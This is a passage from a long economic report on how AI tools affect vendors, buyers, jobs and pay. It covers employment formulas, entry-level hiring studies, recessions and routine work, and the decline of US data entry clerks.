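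Some investment appears to be moving toward practical uses. Ahmed says venture capital has been shifting for several funding cycles from radiology AI to generative AI for unregulated work such as back-office automation. This helps buyers of invoice software but hurts hospitals. The shift happened while overall AI investment was booming, though, so it may not predict what would happen in a general cutback, when back-office start-ups could lose funding too.

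The evidence for the second prediction comes largely from 2022, when interest rates rose sharply. US digital health start-ups had raised more than $29 billion the year before, according to Healthcare Dive. Ghose reports that investors then began telling companies to pursue revenue and profit instead of growth. Olive's hospital customers were also short of money in 2022, their worst financial year since the start of the pandemic. HFMA, an association for hospital finance staff, attributes Olive's end to tighter money, departing clients and promises that the company couldn't keep.

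Olive, however, was a large company. The smaller Etyon, which had turned down venture capital and lived on subscription fees, survived the same period and gained some of Olive's former customers. Its founder said it also benefited from Olive's marketing, which had persuaded hospitals that they needed automation. This is only one pair of companies, but it suggests that needing new investment every year or two is more dangerous than being small. Many small vendors do need it, particularly while still developing a product.

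The number of new radiology AI products in the European register fell from 44 in 2020 to 24 in 2021 and 4 in 2022. Antonissen and colleagues suspect that investors had lost interest in a crowded market and that the stricter Medical Device Regulation made certification slower and more expensive. The timing suggests that regulation mattered a great deal and that the fall was not simply a credit squeeze, because the first big drop came in 2021, when technology investors were unusually generous. Some vendors may also have hurried to get certified before the new rules applied, which would have raised the 2020 count and lowered the later ones.

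Larger companies absorb some of the products that lose their backers. GE HealthCare's planned purchase of icometrix, which makes AI software for MRI scans, was in the news the same week as Bayer's announcement (Ridley, *Week in Review*). One observer of the platform business expected scanner makers to buy the independent platforms. Other vendors didn't need rescuing, and at a large radiology conference later that year, Ahmed found some expanding around the world, while others were still trying to win their first customers (Radiology Business, *Radiology AI vendors shift focus to workflow integration and enterprise value*).

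Fast AI progress can hurt vendors as well. Waystar, which bought two of Olive's products, increased its revenue by 11% in the first quarter of 2026, excluding acquisitions, but its shares had fallen 43% since the start of the year. PitchBook's *AI Kills the RCM Star* (2026) estimates that AI agents and stronger competition will cut the cost of collecting hospital bills from 4–5% of the money collected to below 1%. If AI capabilities leveled off, a vendor like Waystar might face less of this pressure, although cheaper copies of existing models would still push prices down.

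Both predictions could come true in the same cutback. Established products would attract buyers and engineers, while new products for small markets would struggle to get funding. Most installed tools would then keep running, but employers with unusual documents or parts would have fewer products to choose from.

### What a buyer can check

The easiest check is to disconnect the tool from the internet for an hour and see what still works. This shows whether the tool runs locally and whether it depends on somebody else's model. If it depends on somebody else's model, the buyer can ask which model and version the vendor uses, and insist on notice before either changes, in time to repeat the accuracy test.

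Customers should ask whether their payments cover the vendor's costs or it will need new investors next year, and whether it has debts it might be unable to keep up payments on. With a large supplier such as Bayer, a more useful question is how important the product is to the company. The contract should say how long support continues if the vendor drops the product, and whether the same terms apply if another company buys it. For a medical tool, the hospital should also find out who would handle the regulatory upkeep.

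An employer can reduce the damage by keeping its own copies of the labelled images, the corrected output and the test set, in a format that other software can read. A replacement vendor would need these first. Some vendors will also put their code and trained model in escrow, where a third party holds them and releases them to customers if the vendor closes. Escrow is of little use to a wholesaler with nobody who could run the code.

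Spending on such precautions should be proportionate to the risk. If the chance of losing a product is 5% a year and replacing it would cost $40,000, including the disruption, the expected loss is $2,000 a year. A precaution that would halve that loss is worth up to $1,000 a year. A precaution is worth much more if an interruption could harm patients or stop a production line.

Before the vendor closes, the employer can also test its fallback by processing one day's work without the tool, using an open-weight model or people. If the wholesaler's remaining clerks need three days to enter one day's invoices by hand, their backlog will grow by two days of work for every day the tool is down.

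## From hours saved to jobs and pay

A tool that keeps running saves working hours, but the employer decides whether to cut jobs, leave vacancies unfilled, take on more work or have staff do the same work more carefully. Software engineers at some of the companies Armstrong and Shah studied reported finishing a week's work in a fraction of the time, which could mean smaller teams. Other companies planned to use the saved time for backlogged projects.

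### Displacement, cheaper output and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo separate three effects of automation on the demand for labor. Displacement is the loss of work to machines. The productivity effect is the extra work created when automation makes a product cheaper and people buy more of it or spend the savings on other things. The third effect comes from new tasks that need people. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), likewise concludes that a technology's net effect on jobs depends on how strong each of these effects is.

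When a company that types up documents for other firms adopts software that reads clean invoices, the software displaces some of its clerks. If the company then lowers its price, customers may send it old archives that used to be too expensive to digitize, and clerks will handle the pages the software can't read. Someone also has to label training examples and find out why the software keeps misreading one supplier's forms, which nobody did when people typed everything.

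New tasks can create many jobs. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of US workers in 2011–2023 had kinds of jobs introduced since 1970. These jobs pay more because they require new and scarce expertise, which a displaced clerk may not have. The share also took roughly half a century to reach 18%.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it is just good enough to replace workers but saves little money. Self-checkout is a common example. Suppose software that costs $95 replaces $100 of labor. Workers lose $100, but only $5 is left to lower prices or raise profits, so hardly any new demand appears. An employer just above the minimum viable scale is always in this position, since its system costs nearly as much as the people it replaces. A much cheaper tool could displace the same number of workers and still be better for employment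 overall.

### A rule for employment

A simple formula combines displacement with the response of customers:

New employment ÷ old employment = (1 − s) × (1 − λφs)^(−ε) × (1 + g)

Here s is the share of labor the tool saves per unit of output, λ (lambda) is labor's share of the cost, and φ (phi) is the part of the saving that reaches customers as a lower price. ε (epsilon) is the demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent, and g is growth in demand from all other causes.

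Suppose the companies that key documents for customers employ 10,000 clerks, and labor is half of their cost. A tool cuts the labor per document by 30%, so 7,000 clerks could handle the old volume. The cost of a document falls by 15%, and competition forces the companies to cut their prices by the same percentage. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers order about 8% more documents, and the industry needs about 7,600 clerks, or 24% fewer. If the elasticity is 2, customers order 38% more, and employment falls by only 3%. Employment stays the same at an elasticity of about 2.2.

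The result also depends on how much of the saving customers see:

| Demand elasticity | All of the saving passed on | Half passed on | None passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −24% | −27% | −30% |
| 1 | −18% | −24% | −30% |
| 2 | −3% | −18% | −30% |
| 3 | +14% | −12% | −30% |

So-so automation belongs toward the right of this table. If the tool's cost uses up 90% of the labor saving, φ is at most 0.1, and employment falls by 28% even with an elasticity of 2.

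For small savings, the elasticity at which employment holds steady is about 1 ÷ (λφ), so it is very high when labor is a small part of the product's cost. If inspectors account for 2% of the cost of a faucet, saving 30% of their time makes the faucet at most 0.6% cheaper. Few people will buy an extra faucet for that. Even with an elasticity of 2, the factory needs 29% less inspection labor. The same is true of the food wholesaler, whose customers don't decide how much food to buy based on the cost of typing invoices.

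But the faucet factory also buys inspections, and if each check gets cheaper, it may check every faucet instead of one in ten. Someone using the formula can account for this by treating the check as the product and λ as labor's share of the cost of a check. They have to decide whether demand for faucets or demand for checks matters more, and that choice can change the sign of the result.

Estimating the number of jobs in an occupation also requires the elasticity of demand for the whole market, because a single company that cuts its price can take customers from its rivals and may hire while the industry shrinks. Armstrong and Shah note that firms adopting robots have on average added jobs, and that firms without robots may have declined because of the competition.

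The labor saving is easier to measure, but published productivity gains must be converted into time saved. In the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed, generative AI raised productivity by 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. A worker who produces 30% more per hour needs 23% less time for each unit, so the field results correspond to an s of about 13–23%. A saving of 30% would require a productivity gain of 43%. More than 70% of the experiments involved simple, well-defined tasks, so the savings over a whole job could be smaller.

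The formula holds pay constant and leaves out new tasks. It also assumes employers adjust fully to the change in demand, which can take years.

### Spreading the saving over more years

Slower progress gives other growth in demand, and ordinary staff turnover, more time to work. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, demand for document keying grows by 2% a year for other reasons, and 10% of clerks retire or leave each year. These numbers are invented. The same 30% saving then looks quite different depending on how quickly it arrives:

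| | Over 3 years | Over 12 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in employment from the tool alone | −24% | −24% |
| Change including other growth in demand | −19% | −4% |
| Average change per year | −6.9% | −0.3% |
| New hires per year for every 100 clerks | 3 | 10 |

Without the tool, the companies would hire about 12 people a year for every 100 clerks. They don't have to lay anyone off in either case, as long as departures are spread evenly between employers and clerks can do one another's work. But in the fast case they nearly stop hiring for three years, which hurts people looking for their first job as a clerk.

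Employment is the same in both cases after 12 years, because demand keeps growing after the fast change is over. Slower progress gives clerks more time to retire or retrain, but it saves jobs in the long run only if the tool never reaches the full labor saving. If capabilities leveled off when the tool saved 15% of the labor, the tool alone would reduce employment by 12% instead of 24%.

A slowdown in AI price declines may help workers less than a slowdown in capability gains. If tools remain expensive, some employers won't buy them, but those that do will have little saving to pass on. A recession can also concentrate several years of job cuts into a short period.

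### Which tasks go, and what happens to pay

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on pay depends on whether automation removes an occupation's easy tasks or its difficult ones. In their model, everyone in an occupation has to be able to do all the remaining tasks. If automation removes the most difficult tasks, more people qualify for the job, so employment grows and pay falls relative to other occupations. If it removes the easy ones, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more.

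Accounting clerks are an example of the second outcome. Computers took over much of their basic bookkeeping and left them with problems that required specialized knowledge. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in the US fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost some of their more expert tasks, such as computing prices, but kept the counting and stocking. Their numbers grew as their pay fell.

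Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They used software that matches sentences by meaning, and counted tasks without a close match as removed or added. They estimated the expertise a task requires from the words in its description, since rare words that mostly occur in one field tend to indicate specialized knowledge. When an occupation's required expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay grew about 1.8% more and its employment about 5% less than otherwise.

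Employment also depends on the number of tasks. An occupation whose set of tasks grew by 10% had about 14% more employment, holding expertise constant. So a tool that removes easy tasks can reduce employment both by raising the expertise needed to enter the occupation and by leaving fewer tasks to do.

The pattern is statistically clear but explains little of what happened to any one occupation. Changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the variation in pay growth that the other variables leave unexplained. Average pay can also rise simply because lower-paid workers have left, and the data are too imprecise to separate this from raises for those who stayed. Autor and Thompson assume that demand is elastic enough for employment to grow when an occupation becomes more productive. But they acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because demand for accounting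 was limited, which would mean a low ε in the formula above.

Automation can also raise and lower the expertise a job requires at the same time. File clerks no longer operate keypunch machines, and losing this relatively easy task raised the average expertise of their work. But they began entering file numbers and similar information into computer systems, which was even easier and lowered the average by slightly more.

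A data entry clerk's pay and job security depend a lot on which tasks the software leaves. A clerk who deals with disputed invoices and missing order numbers needs to know the business and may be able to ask for higher pay, while one who removes staples and feeds pages into a scanner is easier to replace. A plateau in AI capabilities would not guarantee clerks the better job, because some tasks that are hard for machines, such as handling crumpled paper, are easy for almost anyone. In radiology, licensing would limit how many new workers could enter the field even if a tool took over the hardest part of reading a scan.

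### The work of checking machines

In most of the generative AI uses that Armstrong and Shah studied, people moved from doing a task to supervising it. Other occupations made this change long ago. Pilots have supervised autopilots since the 1950s, and machinists who used to operate a mill by hand now oversee one that follows a computer program.

Jobs overseeing automated systems vary widely. Operators in nuclear power and aerospace generally have interesting, well-paid work, though it can be intense. People who oversee automated equipment in factories often earn less, and employers have more trouble filling those jobs. Armstrong and Shah see a similar range emerging with generative AI, from tedious review of the software's output to more skilled interpretation and troubleshooting.

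The employer has some control over this. A clerk who presses one key to approve hundreds of correct drafts a day has a monotonous job. If the software handles those drafts alone and sends the clerk only the failures, the work is more varied, but there are no easy items to provide a rest. Armstrong and Shah warn that people can be driven out of an otherwise good job if the mental workload is too high or they trust the tool too little. They suggest starting with tasks staff and managers would be happy to lose, since workers resist tools that take over the parts they enjoy.

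Checking also requires people who know what a correct result looks like. An experienced doctor can quickly review a visit note drafted by software. At the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, staff who review AI-drafted regulatory documents need enough experience to judge whether they are right. A novice could assemble the same documents with help from human experts but couldn't tell when to trust the software.

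This creates a training problem if the software takes over the tasks beginners used to learn on. Armstrong and Shah cite a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT for a research task remembered less of their work than those who used a search engine or their own memory. The study is weak evidence about what a trainee inspector learns in a year, but the concern is reasonable. One financial company also worried that its teams were collaborating less, perhaps because staff could ask the software instead of a colleague.

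The companies in the study made no significant layoffs linked to these tools. They were mostly large, established firms, and the researchers interviewed them between 2023 and 2025, when many projects were still new. Most of the interviews were with managers, who may view the work of checking more favorably than the people who do it all day. A new competitor could also organize the work with far fewer people from the start.

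### Switchboard operators and their successors

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that most economic models compare the job market before and after a change but cover little of the transition. The transition for telephone operators is one of the best documented.

Around 1920, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. By 1940, AT&T had installed mechanical switching in more than half of the US telephone network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, compares cities that adopted mechanical switching at different times and follows individual operators through linked census records.

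Most of the jobs disappeared in the cities that switched, but later groups of young women there were no less likely to work. Other clerical and service jobs, some of them new kinds of work, grew enough to make up for the loss. But ten years later, the women who were already operators at the time of the switch were more likely than comparable women to have a lower-paying occupation or no job.

Telephone operators don't fit Autor and Thompson's model well. In the model, a machine always leaves some tasks for people, but operators are one of four occupations in the data whose employment collapsed. Their case is a useful warning for data entry, where one task makes up nearly all of the job.

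Automation that spreads slowly across a country can still come suddenly for an individual worker. AT&T took decades to convert its network, but each exchange changed over on a particular date, and much of the operators' work there ended at once. An office that switches all its invoices to new software in one weekend could affect its clerks similarly, even if most other offices wait years.

### The dispute over entry-level hiring

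Recent US data suggest that early-career workers may now bear most of the adjustment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms continuously in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to language models.

Among workers aged 22–25, employment in the two most exposed occupation groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three groups. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

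The gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, both in exposed jobs and in others. Base pay differed little between more and less exposed jobs, though the records leave out bonuses, overtime and commissions.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly assists. Employment of young workers fell where AI does the task but showed no such pattern where it assists. In occupations that few college graduates enter, the gap extended to workers as old as 30. This suggests that a few years of experience may protect clerks less than they protect graduates.

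Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, dispute the link with AI. They combined monthly unemployment insurance claims with employment figures to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupational groups from 2015 to October 2025. The risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and leveled off after its release. More than 10 million LinkedIn profiles also showed that, even before ChatGPT came out, graduates from 2021 and 2022 were getting fewer of the most exposed jobs than earlier graduates had.

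Frank and colleagues' leading alternative explanation is interest rates, which started to rise in March 2022. When they ignored interest rates, unemployment risk in exposed occupations appeared to rise substantially after ChatGPT's release, but this rise was no longer statistically significant once they allowed rates to affect exposed occupations differently from others. Technology companies were also reversing their pandemic hiring at the time, and a US tax change made software development more expensive.

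Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that some of the decline is an after-effect of the pandemic. Exposed jobs for young people boomed relative to other jobs until mid-2020 and then fell back. But by November 2022 they had returned to about their 2018–2019 position, and the decline continued for more than three years, even after interest rates stabilized and began to fall. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the estimate. That check is limited, because the sensitivity measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods.

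Two other checks cast more doubt on AI as the cause. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. It is hard to know which figure is better, because AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, or graduates may be struggling for unrelated reasons. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 2 points in a national census survey, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services but differed greatly for education, health and public administration.

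The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Unemployment claims come from people who had a job and lost it, so they largely miss graduates who never got one. If employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, claims could stay flat while the payroll gap grows. The LinkedIn data cover beginners, but only include job starts through December 2024. AI probably explains part of the widening since then, but neither study can show how much. Both also use exposure to language models, which is more informative about clerks than about inspectors who work beside a camera.

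The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard ran a more direct test in Denmark by asking workers whether they used AI. They surveyed about 25,000 people in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on either, and they ruled out average effects larger than 1%. According to Frank and colleagues, a second wave of the research again found no measurable effect on earnings, although nearly everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots used them.

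Workers in the original Danish study reported saving only about 3% of their time. If s is 3%, λ is 0.5 and the elasticity is 0.5, the formula implies that employment falls by about 2%, which one year of ordinary demand growth could hide. The Danish result is good evidence that chatbots had changed little by 2024, but it doesn't show what would happen if a tool saved workers 30% of their time.

Employers may also be holding back on hiring because of what they expect AI to do later. Armstrong and Shah could not tell whether the slowdown in hiring junior software engineers came from AI tools themselves or from such expectations. If expectations are the main cause, slower AI progress could revive some hiring once employers noticed it. But in one experiment that Frank and colleagues cite, employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities did not change their hiring plans, even though they raised their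 estimates of how much office work it could automate.

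## Recessions and routine jobs

A sharp fall in AI investment could make credit scarce and cause a wider recession. A recession might delay automation, because firms with falling sales buy less equipment. Or it might bring job losses forward, because a firm that is already cutting staff has a good opportunity to reorganize and may never rehire. US studies mostly point to earlier job losses, and European studies to a delay.

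The timing of job cuts affects how much work clerks lose, even if the same jobs disappear in the end. In the earlier example, a tool that came into use over 12 years reduced the number of document-keying clerks by 24%. If employers spread the cuts evenly, clerks lose 144 years of work over that period for every 100 originally employed. If a recession leads employers to make all the cuts at the end of the second year, the loss is 240 years. If tight credit delays the start by two years and the cuts then proceed at the original pace, the loss within the 12 years is 100 years.

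### Routine jobs in US recessions

Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, report that almost all of the decline in US routine employment between 1980 and 2017 happened during downturns. They use this to explain jobless recoveries, in which output recovers after a recession but employment is slow to follow. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, cite figures showing that US employment grew by a little over 5% in the two years after recessions before 1990, but by just under 1% after recessions since then. Jaimovich and Siu conclude that routine occupations account for the change, because the routine jobs lost in each recession didn't come back.

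Blit (2020), in *Automation and Reallocation*, found the same timing in Canada, where the entire decline in routine employment since the start of the computer revolution happened in three recessions.

The timing alone doesn't show that automation caused the job losses. Factories lay off production workers in any recession, and some of the work may have moved abroad. Jaimovich and Siu classify broad groups of occupations as routine or not, so their figures include many people whose work is only partly routine.

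### Why a slump can speed up reorganization

New software takes up staff time before it saves any. Suppose each of the food wholesaler's five clerks has to spend four weeks cleaning up supplier records, testing an extraction tool and learning to use it. In a busy year, the wholesaler would need temporary staff to keep up with the invoices, which would cost about $23,000 if they were paid for at the same rate as the clerks. If sales fell by 20%, each clerk would have about one free day a week, and they could finish preparing for the new tool in 20 weeks at no extra cost.

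A slump also makes it easier to shrink the team. If a clerk leaves while there are fewer invoices, the wholesaler has no reason to hire a replacement. By the time sales recover, the software can read the additional invoices, so the post stays empty and the job is lost without the software causing a layoff.

Rabensteiner and Guschanski (2025), in *Do recessions accelerate routine-biased technological change in Western Europe?*, review other reasons to expect faster change during recessions. ("Routine-biased" technology replaces people in routine tasks.) Managers may pay more attention to efficiency when sales aren't growing. Layoffs may seem fairer when the employer is responding to a crisis. Inefficient firms may also close, and their customers may move to competitors with newer methods.

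But a recession also makes a tool less profitable. In the earlier example about buying now or waiting, a $100,000 system saved $30,000 a year, for a gain of $50,000 over five years. If the system had 20% less work to do in all five years, it would save $24,000 a year and the gain would fall to $20,000. Managers who don't know how long the slump will last may prefer to keep their cash. And a firm that needs a loan to buy the system can't buy it if the bank refuses, whatever the expected gain.

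Rabensteiner and Guschanski cite evidence for these obstacles too. One study found that weak demand and uncertainty were the main reasons UK firms invested so little after the 2008 financial crisis. Another found that lost access to finance largely explains the persistent fall in patenting in the US areas hit hardest by the Great Depression.

### Hard-hit US areas after 2008

The most detailed evidence that a recession can speed up reorganization comes from job ads. Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, used nearly 100 million US online ads from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. For each of 381 metropolitan areas, they estimated how hard the Great Recession of 2007–2009 hit, using the area's earlier mix of industries and national job losses in each industry. They compared areas at the 90th percentile of severity with areas at the 10th, roughly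 Detroit with Pittsburgh.

By 2010, the share of ads that asked for a particular level of education had risen 5.4 percentage points more in the hard-hit areas. That is substantial, since only about a third of ads had such a requirement in 2007. In 2015, when unemployment rates had converged again, 76% of the difference remained. The share that asked for work experience rose 5.0 points more, and 85% of that difference remained. The shares that asked for computer skills and for analytical skills such as problem solving each rose about 2 points more.

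From 2006 to 2012, employers in hard-hit areas also added 1.5 more PCs per pre-recession employee than employers in lightly hit areas did. Hershbein and Kahn acknowledge that extreme values inflate this surprisingly large number. Without those values, the pattern is similar but the difference is smaller. In the hard-hit areas, firms that invested heavily raised their skill requirements about 30–50% more than firms that invested little.

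Other researchers think employers simply became pickier because so many skilled people were looking for work. Hershbein and Kahn reply that the requirements stayed high after the labor market improved, often at the firms that had raised them first, and that adjusting for the supply of skilled workers changes their results little. This reply is fairly convincing, but the labor market hadn't fully recovered. Relative to 2007, the share of less-educated people with jobs in 2015 was still about 1 percentage point lower in hard-hit areas than in lightly hit ones.

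Clerical and production workers fared very differently. The effects of being in a hard-hit area instead of a lightly hit one were:

| | Clerical, administrative and sales jobs | Production jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layoff risk in 2009, compared with other occupations | Slightly higher | 1.5 percentage points higher |
| Share of local employment | Rose slightly | Fell by about 2 points, then regained about half |
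| Skill requirements, compared with other occupations | Rose more | No lasting extra rise |
| Pay, compared with other occupations | Grew about 0.5% more by 2015 | Little difference |

In hard-hit areas, the recession raised the risk of layoff by about 2.3 percentage points for production workers and 0.8 points for other workers. Clerical workers as a group mostly kept their share of employment, while employers raised their requirements for new hires. The group includes everyone from sales staff to office managers, so data entry clerks could have done much worse than the average.

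Quality inspectors belong to the production group in US statistics. Hershbein and Kahn describe two opposite hypothetical effects of machine vision. In one, a quality control operator no longer has to measure parts and moves on to troubleshooting. In the other, the technology makes manual inspection on the assembly line obsolete. The job ads don't show which outcome was more common.

The comparison also can't show whether the recession made the United States automate faster overall, because it leaves out any change that affected all areas equally. Graetz and Michaels found that the use of computing equipment grows more slowly in downturns, including in the US. Firms in Detroit may therefore have bought more computers than firms in Pittsburgh while firms nationwide bought fewer than they would have without a recession.

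### Weaker evidence outside the United States

Computers have replaced routine work throughout the developed world, so if they cause jobless recoveries in the US, they should cause them in other developed countries too. Graetz and Michaels tested this on data from 71 recessions in 17 developed countries, including the US, between 1970 and 2011. They compared how 28 industries recovered before and after the mid-1980s.

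Across these countries, recoveries had not become clearly more jobless. Growth in hours worked was 0.3 percentage points weaker than in earlier recoveries in the first year after a recession and 0.5 points weaker in the second, differences too small to distinguish from zero. Output growth in the first year was 1.1 points weaker, so employment did no worse than expected given output.

Industries with more routine work didn't recover more slowly than before either, except in the US. In US industries whose work was one standard deviation more routine than average, growth in hours in the first year of recovery fell by about 2 percentage points more after the mid-1980s than it did in the average industry. For all 17 countries together, the figure was about 0.3 points, again too small to distinguish from zero. The results for computer use fit the US pattern a little better, since industries that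 used a lot of computing equipment had somewhat slower job growth in the first year of recent recoveries, though not in the second.

These data end in 2011, early in the recovery from the Great Recession. They are also broken down by industry and education level, not occupation, so they might not show clerks' job losses in an industry that was otherwise hiring.

Using data on occupations up to 2018, Rabensteiner and Guschanski found the opposite of the US pattern in 15 Western European countries. They compared industries whose output fell a lot between 2007 and 2009 with less affected ones. Routine jobs were declining overall, but they held up better in the hard-hit industries. For a job one standard deviation more routine than average, the difference in employment growth was about 2 percentage points a year in their preferred estimate and between 0.7 and 2.8 in others. The hard-hit industries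 also invested less, and by 2010 their stock of buildings and equipment had grown about 3 percentage points less than that of the other industries.

Labor law may explain part of the contrast. A slump makes reorganization cheap only if the employer can easily change its staff, and the US has fewer restrictions on hiring and firing than any of the 15 countries except Denmark. Within Europe, a severe recession was worse for routine jobs in countries with looser rules. But the countries differ in many other ways, and the comparison can't rule out all of them as explanations. Graetz and Michaels mention weaker unions and longer unemployment benefits as other possible reasons for jobless recoveries in the US.

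### The pandemic downturn

In 2020, employers had another reason to automate, because machines don't spread infection. Early US data showed larger job losses in occupations that machines could take over. Ding and Saenz Molina (2020), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, expected most pandemic job losses to be temporary but warned that the automatable jobs might not return. They based the warning on what happened after the Great Recession, since the pandemic recovery had barely begun. A Bank of Canada study, *COVID-19 and Implications for Automation* (2021), found that employment among US women in occupations at high risk of both infection and automation fell more at first and recovered less.

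Evidence from other countries suggests that the effect faded. *Is the Covid-19 Pandemic Fast-Tracking Automation in Developing Countries?* (2023) reports that vacancies and salaried jobs in Colombia fell more in highly automatable occupations, but it found no lasting difference. In the UK, the trade publication Tech Monitor analyzed job ads from 2017 to 2021 and found that demand for clerical and document-management staff had recovered, which it called a "temporary reprieve."

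Employment may now fall more in a downturn than it once did. Egana-delSol and Micco (2024), in *The Role of Technological Change in the Evolution of the Employment to Output Elasticity*, report that a 1% change in output went with a 0.65% change in employment in the 1960s and 1970s, but with a 1.25% change in the last two decades. At these rates, a 4% fall in output would once have reduced employment by 2.6% and would now reduce it by 5%. In the pandemic, the effect was greatest in sectors with many automatable jobs, especially those that had invested heavily in technology. But employment should also rise more when output recovers, so the larger falls don't imply that the jobs are gone for good.

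This evidence can't show how many clerks or inspectors a tool replaced. An automatable job can disappear because the employer closed, and many automatable jobs couldn't be done from home during the pandemic. The pandemic also didn't show what happens when credit is tight, because interest rates were very low. The later fall in young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs began without a recession, so it is a poor guide to what happens during one.

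### A downturn that starts in the AI industry

The closest precedent is probably the US recession of 2001, which followed the collapse of the internet and telecom boom. Other employers could still buy computers and use the new networks, and the recovery was jobless. This suggests that trouble at AI companies wouldn't stop other firms from using AI to avoid rehiring. It is only one case, though, and US factories were also losing work to imports at the time.

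Tight credit would probably delay automation more in factories than in offices. The food wholesaler needs little money up front because it can rent an open-weight model, but a factory has to pay for cameras, lamps and fixtures before an inspection system saves any money.

The effect on routine jobs also depends on whose sales fall. A collapse in AI spending would first reduce sales at data center builders, chipmakers and software companies. The wholesaler's customers would still buy food, so its clerks would stay busy and it would have no special reason to reorganize. A factory that makes cooling equipment for data centers would need fewer inspectors because it was making fewer parts. If it had enough cash, it might use the quiet months to install inspection cameras, and then it wouldn't need all of the inspectors back when orders recovered.

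Clerks may have less room to adapt to another recession than they did after 2008. At that time, employers wanted people who could do what software couldn't, such as interpreting data or solving problems for customers. General-purpose models can now do some of that work, so higher skill requirements might protect fewer jobs. If AI capabilities leveled off during the recession, this danger would be smaller but would remain.

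In the US, a broad recession that reduced office work would be more likely to bring data entry job losses forward than to delay them. The effect on factory inspection is harder to predict, because inspectors would be at high risk of layoff but the factory might not be able to afford the equipment to replace them permanently. In European countries with strict rules on layoffs, a recession seems more likely to delay losses in both jobs.

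The research on routine jobs contains little evidence about radiologists. A recession would probably affect their use of AI mainly through hospital budgets. Dutch radiology departments gave a lack of money as one reason for dropping AI products.

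## Data entry: what happened to the clerks

The United States had 514,000 full-time data entry keyers in 2000 and 180,000 in 2025, a decline of 65%. These figures come from a household survey and appear in FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Nearly all of the decline happened before general-purpose models were in wide use:

| Year | Full-time keyers | Share of the 2000–2025 decline completed |
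| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 514,000 | 0% |
| 2007 | 381,000 | 40% |
| 2009 | 282,000 | 69% |
| 2012 | 259,000 | 76% |
| 2019 | 203,000 | 93% |
| 2022 | 192,000 | 96% |
| 2025 | 180,000 | 100% |

At most about 4% of the decline came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The steepest drop was between 2007 and 2009, when 99,000 jobs disappeared and didn't come back. This fits the pattern of routine jobs disappearing in US recessions.

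The decline has been slower since 2022, at about 2% a year, compared with almost 5% a year from 2000 to 2019. Perhaps the typing that was easiest to eliminate had already gone. But the survey is too noisy to conclude much from three years of data. It shows 29,000 more keyers in 2003 than in 2002, which is more than twice the total change since 2022.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations*, updated in August 2026, gives the newest official projection. It projects that the number of keyers will fall 25.5%, from 131,800 in 2025 (the lower official count) to 98,200 in 2035, while total US employment grows 3.5%. Only typists, telephone operators and switchboard operators are expected to decline faster in percentage terms, and none of the 30 occupations on the list is expected to lose more jobs. The Bureau doesn't attribute these clerical declines simply to AI, according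 to TechInformed. Employers surveyed for the World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs Report 2025 also ranked data entry clerks among the fastest-declining jobs, along with postal clerks and bank tellers. That ranking reflects employers' expectations, so it is weaker evidence than the job counts.

### Where the typing went

At least four changes reduced the need for keyers, and the job counts don't show how much each one contributed.

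Other people began to do the typing. The encyclopedia article *Data Entry Keyer* gives an official count of 330,000 keyers in 2004 and notes that many professionals were by then entering their own data on personal computers. Customers also enter data for shops when they fill in web forms. According to a US postal manager quoted by The Postal Record (2022), Canada Post chose to require customers to print addresses instead of hiring people to decipher them.

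Much information also stopped being recorded on paper. A bar code scanner at a supermarket checkout records each sale, so nobody has to type it in later. Around 2000, the Federal Reserve expected the number of US checks to grow by 1% a year for 15 years, but it fell sharply as cards and electronic transfers replaced them.

Some typing moved to cheaper places. Once a document is a digital image, the person who types it can be anywhere. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) describes how Sun Trust, a bank in the southeastern US, sent images of checks from many sites to an especially efficient keying office near Atlanta. Autor, Levy and Murnane point out that the bank could have sent the images to another country just as easily. Scanning made the move possible, so it is hard to say whether a job lost this way was lost to trade or to technology.

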